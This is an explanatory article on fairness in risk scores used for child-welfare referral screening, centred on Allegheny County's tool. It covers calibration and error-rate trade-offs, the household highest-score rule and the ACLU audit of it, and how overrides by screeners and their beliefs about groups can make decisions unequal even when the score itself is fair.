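# Process and outcome fairness in algorithm-assisted decisions

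## How does a risk score enter a caseworker's decision?

Public agencies must often make decisions about people with little information, and some now give the deciding official a risk score. A risk score is a number, computed from records, that ranks cases by the predicted chance of a stated event, such as a defendant's failure to return to court or a child's removal from home. The official still makes the decision and weighs the score with everything else. For about a decade, much of the public argument over fairness in these systems has been about the score itself, especially whether it works equally well for Black and white people. Fairness also depends on what happens after the score is computed, because officials may respond to the same score differently for different people, and further decisions usually follow before anything happens to the person. The decision pipeline is the whole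 chain from the first report to the final result, including the people who decide at each step.

Researchers have followed this chain most closely in child protection in the United States. State and county agencies there receive reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, called referrals. They either screen in a referral, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one. In the most serious cases, they ask a court to remove the child from home.

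Child welfare agencies screen out more than half of all referrals. They received an estimated 4.365 million in federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent, down from 57.6 percent in 2017, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post on the federal report of the same name. At the end of the process, states counted 532,228 children as victims. Neglect was by far the largest category, affecting 65.4 percent of the 2024 victims, according to the Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation's Children* (2026).

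### One neglect report in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score at the screening step since August 2016. The tool, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, was the first of its kind in child protection. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the steps around it. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped build the tool.

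Suppose a teacher calls to say that two siblings come to school hungry and in dirty clothes, and that their mother seems to be drinking. State staff sort the call first. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, it becomes a Child Protective Services referral, and the county must investigate. The teacher's call alleges neglect, so it becomes a General Protective Services referral, and here the county has a choice. In 2017 these made up 11,751 of the county's 15,768 referrals, by the count in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The software computes a score for both kinds, but screeners use it only for the second. (National statistics are a poor guide to this group: as Child Welfare Monitor points out, Pennsylvania's General Protective Services referrals do not appear in the federal data at all.)

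The call then goes to a screener in a central county office. The screener spends 30 to 60 minutes recording the allegation, adding the other members of the household and looking them up in the county's Data Warehouse. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this database held more than 640 million records on about a million people, including records of mental health care, jail stays and public benefits. The screener can see, for instance, whether a child has been in foster care or whether an adult in the home has an arrest record.

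Until 2016, screeners relied only on that search and their own judgment. The county gave them little guidance on how to weigh the records and could not tell whether they had read them. Screeners also didn't find out what happened to the families, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. When the developers scored old referrals, they found that screeners had sent 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and had closed about one in four of the cases the model would have screened in. Now the screener must click a button to produce a score before anyone can decide whether to investigate. The screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides.

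### What the score predicts and how it looks on the screen

For each child in the home, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county screens in the referral. It uses the child's birth record and, for everyone named on the referral, earlier referrals, court and jail records, and use of other county services. Race is not an input, although the county acknowledges that some inputs, such as criminal history, correlate with race. The score is a whole number on a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). Among the highest-scoring children in the developers' historical data, about half of those screened in entered foster care within two years, so a score of 20 does not mean that removal is certain.

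The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years. This description is imprecise because the model predicts removal, which a court decides at an agency's request, and some harmed children are never removed. The county responds that removal is "reasonably independent" of the agency that uses the score, because a judge makes the ruling and lawyers represent the parents, child and county.

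The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If one sibling scores 12 and the other 16, the screen shows 16. This makes sense for a decision that covers the whole family, but it also means that, other things being equal, a household with more children is more likely to show a high score. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals involving Black children tend to list more children, and more young ones. The display rule could therefore raise the scores that screeners see for these referrals even if the model scored each child without any skew.

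For very high or very low scores, a default protocol replaces the number. This rule sets the expected decision unless someone changes it. The county has moved the cut-offs several times. The table shows the cut-offs that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gave in April 2024, and the approval rules in the last column come from Rittenhouse and colleagues.

| Highest score and ages of the children | What the screener sees | Default | Going against the default |
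|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Screen in | A supervisor must approve it |
| 1–12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Screen out | Needs no supervisor's approval |
| Any other combination | The number | None | Does not arise |

The high-risk default is stronger than the low-risk default. A supervisor must take an extra step to close a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-risk one, so the design favours investigation. An earlier version of the low-risk rule also required a score below 11 and no child under 12, and at first it covered only about 4 percent of referrals.

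A decision that goes against the score or its default is an override, and overrides are common. Staff followed the automatic screen-in flag in 61 percent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The same agency's breakdown for the first version of the tool, used until November 2018, shows that decisions tracked the score only loosely. Screeners and supervisors sent 47 percent of "high" referrals for investigation, compared with 42 percent of "medium" ones and 31 percent of "low" ones. In a February 2017 survey of call screeners, 11 percent said they always used the tool and another 28 percent said they almost always did.

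These figures are old, and the county has since rebuilt the model and changed the protocols. But they show that the algorithm did not decide by itself in the early years. More than a third of the families with the strongest flag were not investigated, and something other than the score separated them from the rest. Often that was probably good information. The screener has heard the teacher's account of this week, which is missing from the past records the model uses. A supervisor who knows that a grandmother has just moved in to look after the children has a sound reason to override the score. But nothing guarantees that supervisors will find such reasons equally often for every kind of family.

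As of April 2017, about one referral in ten had no score because the county had no information on anyone in the household beyond basics such as age and address. Screeners handle these cases as they did before the score was introduced.

### After the screening decision

If the supervisor screens in the teacher's report, it passes to an investigator in a regional field office. The investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and has 60 days to finish. Neither the investigator nor the caseworkers who take over afterwards see the score. When the tool was new, the Associated Press reported that county officials kept the score from investigators to avoid biasing them. In 2019 the county said it was considering whether to change this rule, but it was still in force in April 2024.

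During or after the investigation, the investigator and a supervisor decide whether to open a case. An open case can mean visits from a social worker or help such as drug treatment, which the parents may accept voluntarily or under an order. If the agency thinks the children cannot safely stay at home, it goes to court. *How the Child Welfare System Works*, a federal guide from Child Welfare Information Gateway, describes the usual sequence, in which the court can place a child in temporary care during the investigation and later holds a hearing to take evidence and decide whether maltreatment occurred. In Allegheny County, the court does not see the score either.

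While the first version of the tool was in use, the county screened in about 41 of every 100 neglect referrals and opened a case for about 16. In about 4 of the 100, at least one child left home within 90 days of the screening decision.

Withholding the score from investigators and judges limits its influence but does not end it. They form their own view of each family, but the score has helped determine which families they see. If it leads screeners to pass on a different mix of referrals, the mix of removals can change too, although nobody who took part in a removal saw the score. Withholding the score also keeps it out of court, where parents have a lawyer and can contest the agency's case, even though the score helped bring them there.

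### The score, the decisions and the results

People who argue over whether such a system is fair are often talking about different parts of it. Some mean score fairness, which a risk score has if it passes a stated statistical test across groups. One such test checks whether Black and white children whose referrals score 15 are later removed from their homes equally often. An analyst can run this test on records of scores and later events without watching screeners work.

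Others use "fairness" to mean how the agency treats people. Process fairness requires staff to treat similar cases the same way at every step, regardless of the family's group, and to follow a procedure that the people affected can see and challenge. For example, two families might each have the same allegation, a similar history and a score of 19, but the supervisor lets the high-risk flag stand for the Black family and overrides it for the white one. If this happens regularly, the process is unfair, but no test of the score will reveal it, because both families got the same score.

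Outcome fairness means that people with equal need end up with equal burdens and benefits, whatever their group. An investigation is a burden, and losing a child is a far heavier one. Help with addiction or housing is a benefit, but being found to need protection does not guarantee it. Of the 532,228 children whom states counted as victims in 2024, 296,738, or about 56 percent, received services of some kind. Two groups could be investigated at the same rate and still fare differently if one mostly gets treatment and the other mostly gets monitoring.

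None of these properties guarantees the others. A supervisor may correct for a skewed score or undermine a good one, depending on how careful they are. Even perfectly consistent screening cannot undo the effects of a later shortage of treatment places.

In other public decisions, too, a person or a later step comes between the score and the outcome. A judge at a bail hearing may see a score for the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, often with a recommendation. Housing programs rank homeless applicants by score, and benefit agencies use scores to choose which claims to check.

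### How widely agencies use such scores in 2026

Most American child protection agencies do not use predictive models. The Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency in charge of the field, wrote in its March 2026 issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* that most agencies still depend on manual tools, in which a worker answers fixed questions and adds up weights. The brief argues for replacing these tools with predictive models. About two thirds of states used some form of the most common manual tool, Structured Decision Making, as of April 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

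Predictive models are rare by comparison. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended a federal meeting on the subject in December 2025, and that only four of the states there had counties with such models. In 2026, StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, an article on pilot projects due to start that September, still put the number of adopters at "only a handful".

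Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, a paper that argues for the tools, lists the leading users: Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania, Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado, Los Angeles County, and Idaho, which runs a model statewide. The list is probably incomplete, since StateScoop also counts New York City among the adopters. These places do not all use a score at the same point. In Los Angeles County it goes to the supervisors of investigations already under way, while Idaho uses its model both at intake and in supervising investigations. A finding about call screeners in Pittsburgh may not apply to an office where an investigator's supervisor is the first to see the score.

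## What do fairness tests of a risk score check, and what do they miss?

To test whether a risk score is fair, an analyst needs records of past cases that show each person's group, their score, and whether the predicted event later happened. The analyst can compare groups in several ways, and a score can do well on one comparison and badly on another.

In 2016, a dispute over COMPAS, a score used in American criminal courts for the chance that a defendant will reoffend, brought this problem to public attention. Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica found that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly marked white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Other analysts replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent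 Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score with this property will almost always have the kind of flaw the journalists reported.

### Calibration, error rates and ranking accuracy

In the formulas below, S is the score and G is the person's group. Y is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it does not.

Calibration by group means that, among cases with the same score, the event happens equally often in every group. For every score s and any two groups a and b:

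P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

If a score is calibrated, a screener can read a 15 the same way for every family. Otherwise, a 15 corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups, and the screener has a reason to consider race when reading it.

Error rates depend on a cut-off c, at or above which the tool flags a case. For each group g:

False positive rate = P(S ≥ c | Y = 0, G = g)

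False negative rate = P(S < c | Y = 1, G = g)

The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who never experience the event. The false negative rate is the share not flagged among people who do. A score passes this test if each rate is the same across groups.

Ranking accuracy needs no cut-off. Take one random child from group g whom a court later removed from home, with score S₁, and one random child from the same group who stayed at home, with score S₀. The usual measure, called the area under the curve or AUC, is the chance that the removed child has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

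AUC(g) = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Equal ranking accuracy means every group has the same AUC. This is a weak requirement, because it compares children only with others in their own group. If a fault in the software added ten points to every Black child's score, the AUC for Black children would not change. A stricter version, the cross-group AUC, compares removed children from one group with children from another group who were not removed.

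### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Suppose a county gives a high or low risk score to each child in two groups of 200, A and B. A high score means a 50 percent chance of removal, and a low score means a 10 percent chance. The predictions turn out to be exactly right in both groups, but group A has more children with high scores.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals among children with a high score | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
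| Removals among children with a low score | 10 of 100 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Removals among all children | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 50 of 140 (36%) | 25 of 160 (16%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 60 (17%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |

This score is perfectly calibrated, and it ranks children about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.74 in group A and 0.73 in group B. But among children who stay at home, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have a high score, and among children whom a court removes, those in group B are more than twice as likely to have a low score.

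Group A has more false positives even though nobody biased the score against it. More of its children have a 50 percent risk, and half of those children stay at home and count as false positives. The county could equalize the error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group, but it would then treat children with the same risk differently.

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that experiences the event. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the group's average score must equal p. Let x be the average score among people who do not experience the event, and y the average among those who do. Then:

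p = p·y + (1 − p)·x

Kleinberg and colleagues use a general version of equal error rates, which requires x to be the same in both groups, and y as well. The equation rearranges to p(1 − y + x) = x. If p differs between the groups while x and y do not, it holds for both groups only when 1 − y + x is zero. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y must be 1 and x must be 0.

The only two exceptions are therefore perfect prediction, where everyone who will experience the event scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, and equal base rates, where the event is equally common in both groups. If base rates are equal, even a useless score can satisfy every condition, since an agency could give everybody the same average score. A score can nearly satisfy all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem covers human judgments of risk as well as computed ones.

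Because the result concerns average scores, a calibrated score with many levels may happen to have equal error rates at one cut-off, but it cannot have them at every cut-off unless one of the exceptions applies. In practice, critics can nearly always find a test that a score fails, and its defenders can often point to one that it passes.

### The 2018 checks in Allegheny County

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) reports all of these comparisons for the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, with mixed results. The research team included the tool's developers.

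The researchers had 76,964 records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child on each referral. They used only the 46,503 from referrals the county had screened in, and set aside 14,417 of these for testing. In the developers' original evaluation, the same children, and siblings from the same referral, appeared in both the training and the test data, which made the tool look more accurate than it was. To correct this, the researchers built a copy of the tool from the training records alone and tested the copy. They also tested a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, as a possible replacement.

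The researchers checked calibration only for Black and white children, and the copy failed that check at both ends of the scale. At the top score of 20, 50 percent of Black children were removed from home within two years, compared with 30 percent of white children. White children who scored 20 had about the same chance of removal as Black children who scored 18. On these figures, the tool overstated the risk for the highest-scoring white children relative to Black children, which is the opposite of what most critics fear. The random forest did better at low scores but still had a gap between the groups at the top. The researchers said they were looking into the cause and might adjust the scores within each group.

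To measure error rates, the researchers set the cut-off at a score of 16, which flags about a quarter of children. They counted a false positive when a child scored 16 or more and was still at home two years later. Across all groups, the copy flagged 54 percent of the children who were removed from home and 20 percent of those who were not. Both error rates differed considerably between racial groups, and mixed-race children had a significantly higher false positive rate. The researchers point out that an investigation can be justified even if it doesn't end in removal, so not all of these false positives would be mistakes.

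Ranking accuracy was more even. It was about the same for Black, white, mixed-race and "other" children, and noticeably different only for children of unknown race. Similar checks by poverty and sex gave no strong sign of bias.

Black children also tended to get higher scores. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) reports that through 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored between 15 and 20, compared with 39 percent of white children. This difference violates none of the tests, but it resembles the table above, where a group with more high scores also has more false positives.

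These checks tested a copy of the tool's first version, so they cannot show how well the current version would perform. Even if the copy had passed every check, several questions would have remained open.

### Removal is not the same as harm

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a thought experiment they call the oracle test, in which a tool correctly predicts, for every child, whether a court will order removal. Any concern that remains cannot be about the accuracy of the prediction. One such concern is that removal is itself a decision by officials and only a stand-in for serious maltreatment.

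Suppose that among children who score 20, courts remove 30 of every 100 in both group A and group B. Measured by removals, the score is calibrated at that level. Suppose also that courts never remove a safe child, but that they remove three quarters of the endangered children in group A and only half of those in group B. Then, among children with this score, 40 of every 100 in group A are in danger, compared with 60 of every 100 in group B. The same score means different levels of danger in the two groups, and no test that uses removals as the outcome would detect the difference.

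The gap at score 20 in Allegheny County is hard to interpret for the same reason. The model may have understated the danger to Black children, or investigators and judges may have removed Black children more readily than white children in equal danger. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Adjusting the scores to match removal rates would raise Black children's scores relative to white children's. If the gap came from biased removals, the adjustment would build that bias into the score.

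The developers chose removal because it is serious and easy to observe, and because call screeners don't decide it, which lowers the risk that the tool simply learns to predict its own users' decisions. The judge's role, which the county stresses, makes removal more independent of the agency, but removal still isn't a measure of harm, since judges see only the cases that the agency brings. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again after the county closed a referral. The county's leaders never liked this second score. People report families for many reasons, and a county review found that the score was a poor guide to which referrals needed investigation.

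Hospital records offer a partial check, because they do not depend on what the child protection agency decides. In its 2018 answers, the county reported that 0.65 percent of children with the top removal score had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of children with the lowest score. Children with higher scores also had more hospital visits for a broad range of other injuries. This is good evidence that the score reflects real danger as well as the agency's habits. But the figures pool all children, so they cannot show whether the score tracks injury equally well for Black and white children.

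Newer work has the same problem. Rittenhouse and colleagues use foster care placement to judge whether a screening decision was right, which assumes that courts remove only children who have been maltreated. They acknowledge that this may not always be true, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often courts make mistakes.

### The missing outcomes of closed referrals

When Allegheny County screens out a report, nobody learns whether an investigation would have led to removal. This is called the selective labels problem, because the data include only the outcomes that followed the decisions officials actually made. Between April 2010 and May 2016, the county screened out 52 percent of reports, so the outcome the model predicts was missing for most of them.

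The calibration test therefore measures

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g, screened in)

while a screener who has not yet decided needs to know

P(Y = 1 if screened in | S = s, G = g)

The two are equal if, among children in the same group with the same score, the choice of whom to investigate is unrelated to their risk. But screeners are supposed to choose according to risk. They hear the caller's allegations, which the model does not use, and try to pick out the more worrying cases.

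This can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose screeners investigate white families only when the caller describes something alarming, but investigate Black families on weaker grounds. Among investigated children with the same score, the white children would then be in more danger on average, and a larger share of them would be removed from home. An analyst would conclude that the score understates the risk for white children, even if it was equally accurate for both groups among all reported children.

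Researchers who study bail can partly solve this problem because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. They can use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what might have happened to those detained by stricter ones. Chouldechova and colleagues could not apply this method directly because Allegheny's screeners and supervisors work in the same office and influence each other's decisions.

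They did have some information about the cases the county screened out, because 53 percent of those children were referred again within two years. In a preliminary analysis, the models still performed well for children who were soon referred again and then investigated. That is reassuring, but these children's families are probably not typical of all the families whose referrals the county screened out.

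### From a child's score to a family's flag

A fitted model produces a probability for each child. Before a screener sees anything, someone must decide how to turn those probabilities into scores and flags. These choices can change which families the tool flags, even when the model stays the same.

The Allegheny developers sorted the probabilities into twenty bands, each holding 5 percent of the children in their data. The score therefore ranks children but does not measure risk in equal steps. Two children who score 19 may differ more in actual risk than a child who scores 6 and a child who scores 10. Chouldechova and colleagues say that the choice of a 20-point scale was "not a principled decision". A cut-off of 18 flags about 15 percent of children, and one of 16 flags about 25 percent. Moving the cut-off changes both error rates but not calibration.

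The rule that screeners see only the highest score in a household has a larger effect. If each child had a 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39 percent chance of reaching the cut-off. Siblings share much of their history, so the real increase is smaller.

In *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such effects. The county gave the auditors almost the same 2010–2014 records that the developers had used, along with the weights of the version running in July 2021. The auditors calculated the scores that the children in those records would have received, then compared different ways of presenting the scores.

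They describe a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the 5-year-old. If the screener saw only that child's score, the family would look low risk, but under the county's rule, the eldest child's score puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol.

The ACLU audit found that, using each child's own score, Black and non-Black families received most scores at similar rates, except at 1 and 20. A wide gap appeared when the auditors applied the county's household rule. The table gives the audit's main figures, which count a household as Black if the records list at least one person on the referral as Black.

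| Share of households on referrals, 2010–2014 | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would have had the "high-risk" label | 33% | 20% |
| Same, where the referral lists five or more people | 47.4% | 30% |
| Someone has a juvenile probation record | 27% | 9% |
| Someone has ever been in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Someone has ever been eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

Family size does not fully explain the gap, because Black households had higher average scores than non-Black households of the same size. The permanent markers in the last three rows may also contribute, because the model used them as inputs and a larger household is more likely to include someone who has one.

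The auditors also retrained the model without the permanent markers. The AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, and the racial gap among the largest referrals narrowed from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. The developers could therefore have narrowed the gap slightly with almost no loss of overall accuracy, although most of the gap would have remained.

The tool also often looked best when the auditors tested it child by child, as the developers had. When they tested the household scores that screeners see, they sometimes found lower accuracy, more false positives and larger racial gaps. The tool's cross-group AUC was significantly worse for Black people than for non-Black people, however the scores were presented.

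The audit simulates flags for families whom the county handled before the tool existed, so it does not show how screeners respond to the flags. It covers a version that the county has since replaced, though the auditors believe that several of the same design choices remain. A gap in flags is also not necessarily an error, because a fair tool would flag more of the Black households if children in them were more often in danger. The auditors decline to say whether the tool is fair, but their results show that testing individual children's scores cannot establish whether a system that flags whole families is fair.

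The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published the audit. The ACLU's summary, *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families in This Pennsylvania County*, adds that the tool's designers did not respond either. Both have defended parts of the tool elsewhere. In January 2023, before the audit came out, the county told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) that it used data related to disability because they help predict removal. It also said it knew of no concerns about these data from earlier evaluations or community feedback. Putnam-Hornstein similarly argued in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that every child welfare risk tool the developers knew of considers parents' mental health and substance use, and she stressed that the county's tool is "advisory only".

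Neither statement covers the highest-score rule. The county has a reason to consider every child, because its staff had to assess all the children on a referral even before the tool existed. But that requirement doesn't determine how to display the results, since the screen could show a separate score for each child.

### The score is not the decision

The main gap in the fairness tests is that they treat the score as the decision, although the tool only advises, as Putnam-Hornstein points out. An analyst does this, for example, when counting a child with a score of 16 as a false positive. The resulting error rates are those of a hypothetical agency that investigates every family above the cut-off and none below it. Allegheny County's supervisors did not work that way in the tool's early years, when they often overrode it.

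The rate that matters to families is how often the agency investigates when there is no need. If Y = 0 marks the children whom a court would not remove even after an investigation, that rate for group g is:

P(investigated | Y = 0, G = g) = Σₛ P(investigated | S = s, Y = 0, G = g) × P(S = s | Y = 0, G = g)

The sum runs over all the scores. A false positive test of the score examines only the final factor, how the scores are spread among these children. The factor before it, how often supervisors investigate these children at each score, can differ between groups even when the scores do not. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore concluded that fairness is "a process property, not just a model property".

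## How can a fair score lead to unequal decisions?

A group's screen-in rate depends on how its referrals are spread across the scores and on how often staff investigate that group at each score. For group g:

P(screened in | G = g) = Σₛ P(S = s | G = g) × P(screened in | S = s, G = g)

The first factor is the share of the group's referrals with score s. The second factor, the response rate, is the share of those referrals that staff screen in. No fairness test of the score measures the response rate.

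If staff act on the score alone and apply the same rule to everyone, a score with equal error rates produces decisions with equal error rates. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (Morgan and Pass, 2017) notes that this is true of any such rule, even a partly random one. The guarantee ends once staff consider anything else, as the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, points out in its workshop report *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019).

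The gap between two groups can be split into a part due to their scores and a part due to the response. Let q be the share of a group's referrals at a given score and r the response rate there, with a bar for the average of the two groups:

Gap = Σₛ (q_B − q_A) × r̄ + Σₛ q̄ × (r_B − r_A)

The first sum is zero if both groups have the same spread of scores, and the second is zero if staff respond to both groups alike.

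### Two groups with identical scores

Suppose a county receives 1,000 referrals from group A and 1,000 from group B, each about one child. "Harmed" means the child would suffer harm if the county did nothing. No real county could know this for every child, but in this example we do.

| Score | Referrals in each group | Harmed | Screened in before the tool, both groups | After, group A | After, group B |
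|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 5% | 30% | 15% | 28% |
| Medium | 300 | 15% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| High | 100 | 40% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 11.5% | 41% | 33% | 40.8% |

This score passes every test described so far because a given value means the same chance of harm in both groups, and both groups have the same distribution of values.

Before the tool, staff screened in 41 percent of referrals in each group. With the tool, they investigate low-scoring families in group B more often than those in group A, screening in 168 of B's low-scoring referrals and 90 of A's. This difference accounts for the entire gap of 7.8 percentage points between the groups, because low scores make up 60 percent of referrals and the screen-in rates for those referrals differ by 13 points.

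The errors also become unequal. The next table assumes that, among referrals with the same score, staff are no more likely to pick the harmed children than the others.

| | Before, both groups | After, group A | After, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded investigations, as a share of the 885 unharmed children | 39% | 30% | 39% |
| Missed harm, as a share of the 115 harmed children | 45% | 45% | 42% |

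Across the county, staff carry out 738 investigations instead of 820 and miss slightly fewer harmed children. But nearly all the reduction in unneeded investigations is in group A, and a low-scoring family in group B is now almost twice as likely to be investigated as a group A family with the same score.

Whether the county can defend group B's higher screen-in rate depends on the assumption about staff judgment. If staff choose at random within the low scores, the 78 extra investigations in group B find about four harmed children. If staff can instead use the callers' accounts to find all 30 harmed children among B's low-scoring referrals, missed harm in group B would fall to 23 percent, and the county could defend the higher rate. The screen-in rates would be the same in both cases, so they can't establish on their own whether the gap is an unwarranted disparity, which researchers define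 as a gap that remains when they compare people with the same underlying need or risk.

### Selective overrides

In the example, staff accept a low score for one group and override it for the other. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, showed in an experiment how such a pattern can arise from a calibrated score that does not use race. They used records of felony defendants released before trial to build a model that predicted the chance that a defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date. They then paid 554 online workers to estimate the same chance for 25 defendants each. All participants saw each defendant's race and record, but only a randomly chosen group also saw the model's prediction.

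When the model's prediction was lower than the average unaided guess, participants moved their estimates about 60 percent of the way towards it, whatever the defendant's race. When the prediction was higher, they moved 68 percent of the way for Black defendants and 54 percent for white defendants. Their estimates also exceeded the model's prediction 30 percent of the time for Black defendants and 22 percent of the time for white defendants.

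Much of this came from double counting. Participants tended to go above the prediction for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, although the model had already used that information. Black defendants had more of these on their records, on average. Once the researchers took such characteristics into account, race had no significant link to whether participants went above or below the prediction. A call screener could make the same mistake without any hostility to a group, by treating a long history of referrals as a reason to go above a score that already reflects it.

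The participants weren't judges, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. As in the invented county, they responded unevenly to the predictions, but their estimates still became more accurate for both races, by a similar share of the possible improvement. Researchers have also found officials in real courts and agencies who respond differently to the same score. In Virginia, for example, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score, according to research cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a risk tool.

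### Defaults that apply to only some families

A default protocol affects only the cases it covers. In the example, a rule requiring a supervisor's approval to close any high-scoring referral could explain why staff screen in 90 percent of these referrals in both groups. The rule would not affect low-scoring referrals, where staff still have full discretion and the groups' screen-in rates differ.

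The conditions for applying a default can also exclude one group more than another. Allegheny County's low-risk protocol excludes any referral with a child under 7, and referrals involving Black children tend to list more young children. A low-scoring Black family is therefore probably less likely than other low-scoring families to get the default that favours closing the case, even if the score itself is perfectly fair.

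Even families with the same displayed score may fall under different rules. The first version of the county's tool showed screeners the higher of the removal and repeat-referral scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the requirement for a supervisor's approval depended on the removal score alone. A family with a displayed score of 19 could therefore face the strict default or no default, depending on which model produced the score. If a larger share of one group's high scores came from the repeat-referral model, staff would have had more discretion over that group's cases.

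### Beliefs about the group

An official who knows a family's group may combine the score with a belief about how risky that group is. Morgan and Pass prove that even if a score has equal error rates across groups, an official who wants to make accurate decisions will in some situations do better by treating the groups differently. This holds unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

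Suppose a tool flags 60 percent of children who will be harmed and 20 percent of those who won't, in each of two groups. Harm affects 20 percent of children in group A and 10 percent in group B. Then 43 percent of the flagged children in group A will be harmed, but only 25 percent in group B. A supervisor who investigates whenever the risk exceeds one in three would investigate every flagged child in group A and none in group B. Equalizing the score's error rates therefore gives the people who use it a reason to make unequal decisions.

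In the invented county, base rates are equal and the score is calibrated, so staff have no accuracy-based reason to treat the groups differently. They could still do so because of a mistaken belief. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) studies this case with a mathematical model and an experiment.

In the model, an official estimates an outcome for one person, knowing the person's record and group. The official starts with a belief about each group and then sees a prediction, which is the average outcome in past cases with the same record. A group-blind prediction averages over both groups, while a group-specific one uses only past cases from the person's own group. Let δ be the gap that the official believes exists between the groups and Δ the true gap. In the simplest version, with equal numbers of past cases from each group, the gap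 in the official's final estimates is, on average:

Group-blind prediction: δ

Group-specific prediction: w·δ + (1 − w)·Δ

The weight w is σ² / (σ² + nτ²/2), where n is the number of past cases, σ² is how much outcomes vary between similar people, and τ² is how unsure the official is of the initial belief. w gets smaller, and the official's estimates move closer to the truth, when there are more past cases or the official is less sure of the initial belief.

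In the following invented case, risk runs from 0 to 100, w is one quarter, and the predictions match the true averages.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official believes at first | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| True risk | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Estimate after a group-blind prediction of 15 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 10 |
| Estimate after group-specific predictions of 14 and 16 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 4 |

The official learns from the group-blind prediction that families in general are less risky than expected. The official lowers both estimates by 7.5 points but learns nothing about the difference between the groups, so the 10-point gap remains. The group-specific predictions show that the difference is small.

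If software made the decisions, the ranking would be reversed, because the group-blind prediction would produce no gap and the group-specific ones would produce a gap of 2. Removing a protected trait such as race or sex from a score can therefore narrow the gap when software decides and widen it when a person does. In the table, where a person decides, the group-blind prediction leaves the gap as large as it would have been with no score.

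Gillis and colleagues prove a more general version, in which an official overestimates the true gap but is open to evidence. With enough past cases, group-specific predictions make the gap in the official's decisions smaller than the gap the official believed in, while group-blind predictions do not. If the true gap is above zero, group-specific predictions also make the decisions more accurate, so the usual trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment disappears.

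This result depends on strong conditions. The official must be acting on a mistaken belief and not dislike of a group, since better information won't remove dislike. The past data must also be unbiased, which is doubtful where the recorded outcome is itself an official's decision, as with court-ordered removals. The law may also forbid using the trait. The result extends to inputs closely correlated with the trait, so removing those may not narrow a gap either.

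### The experiment on maths scores

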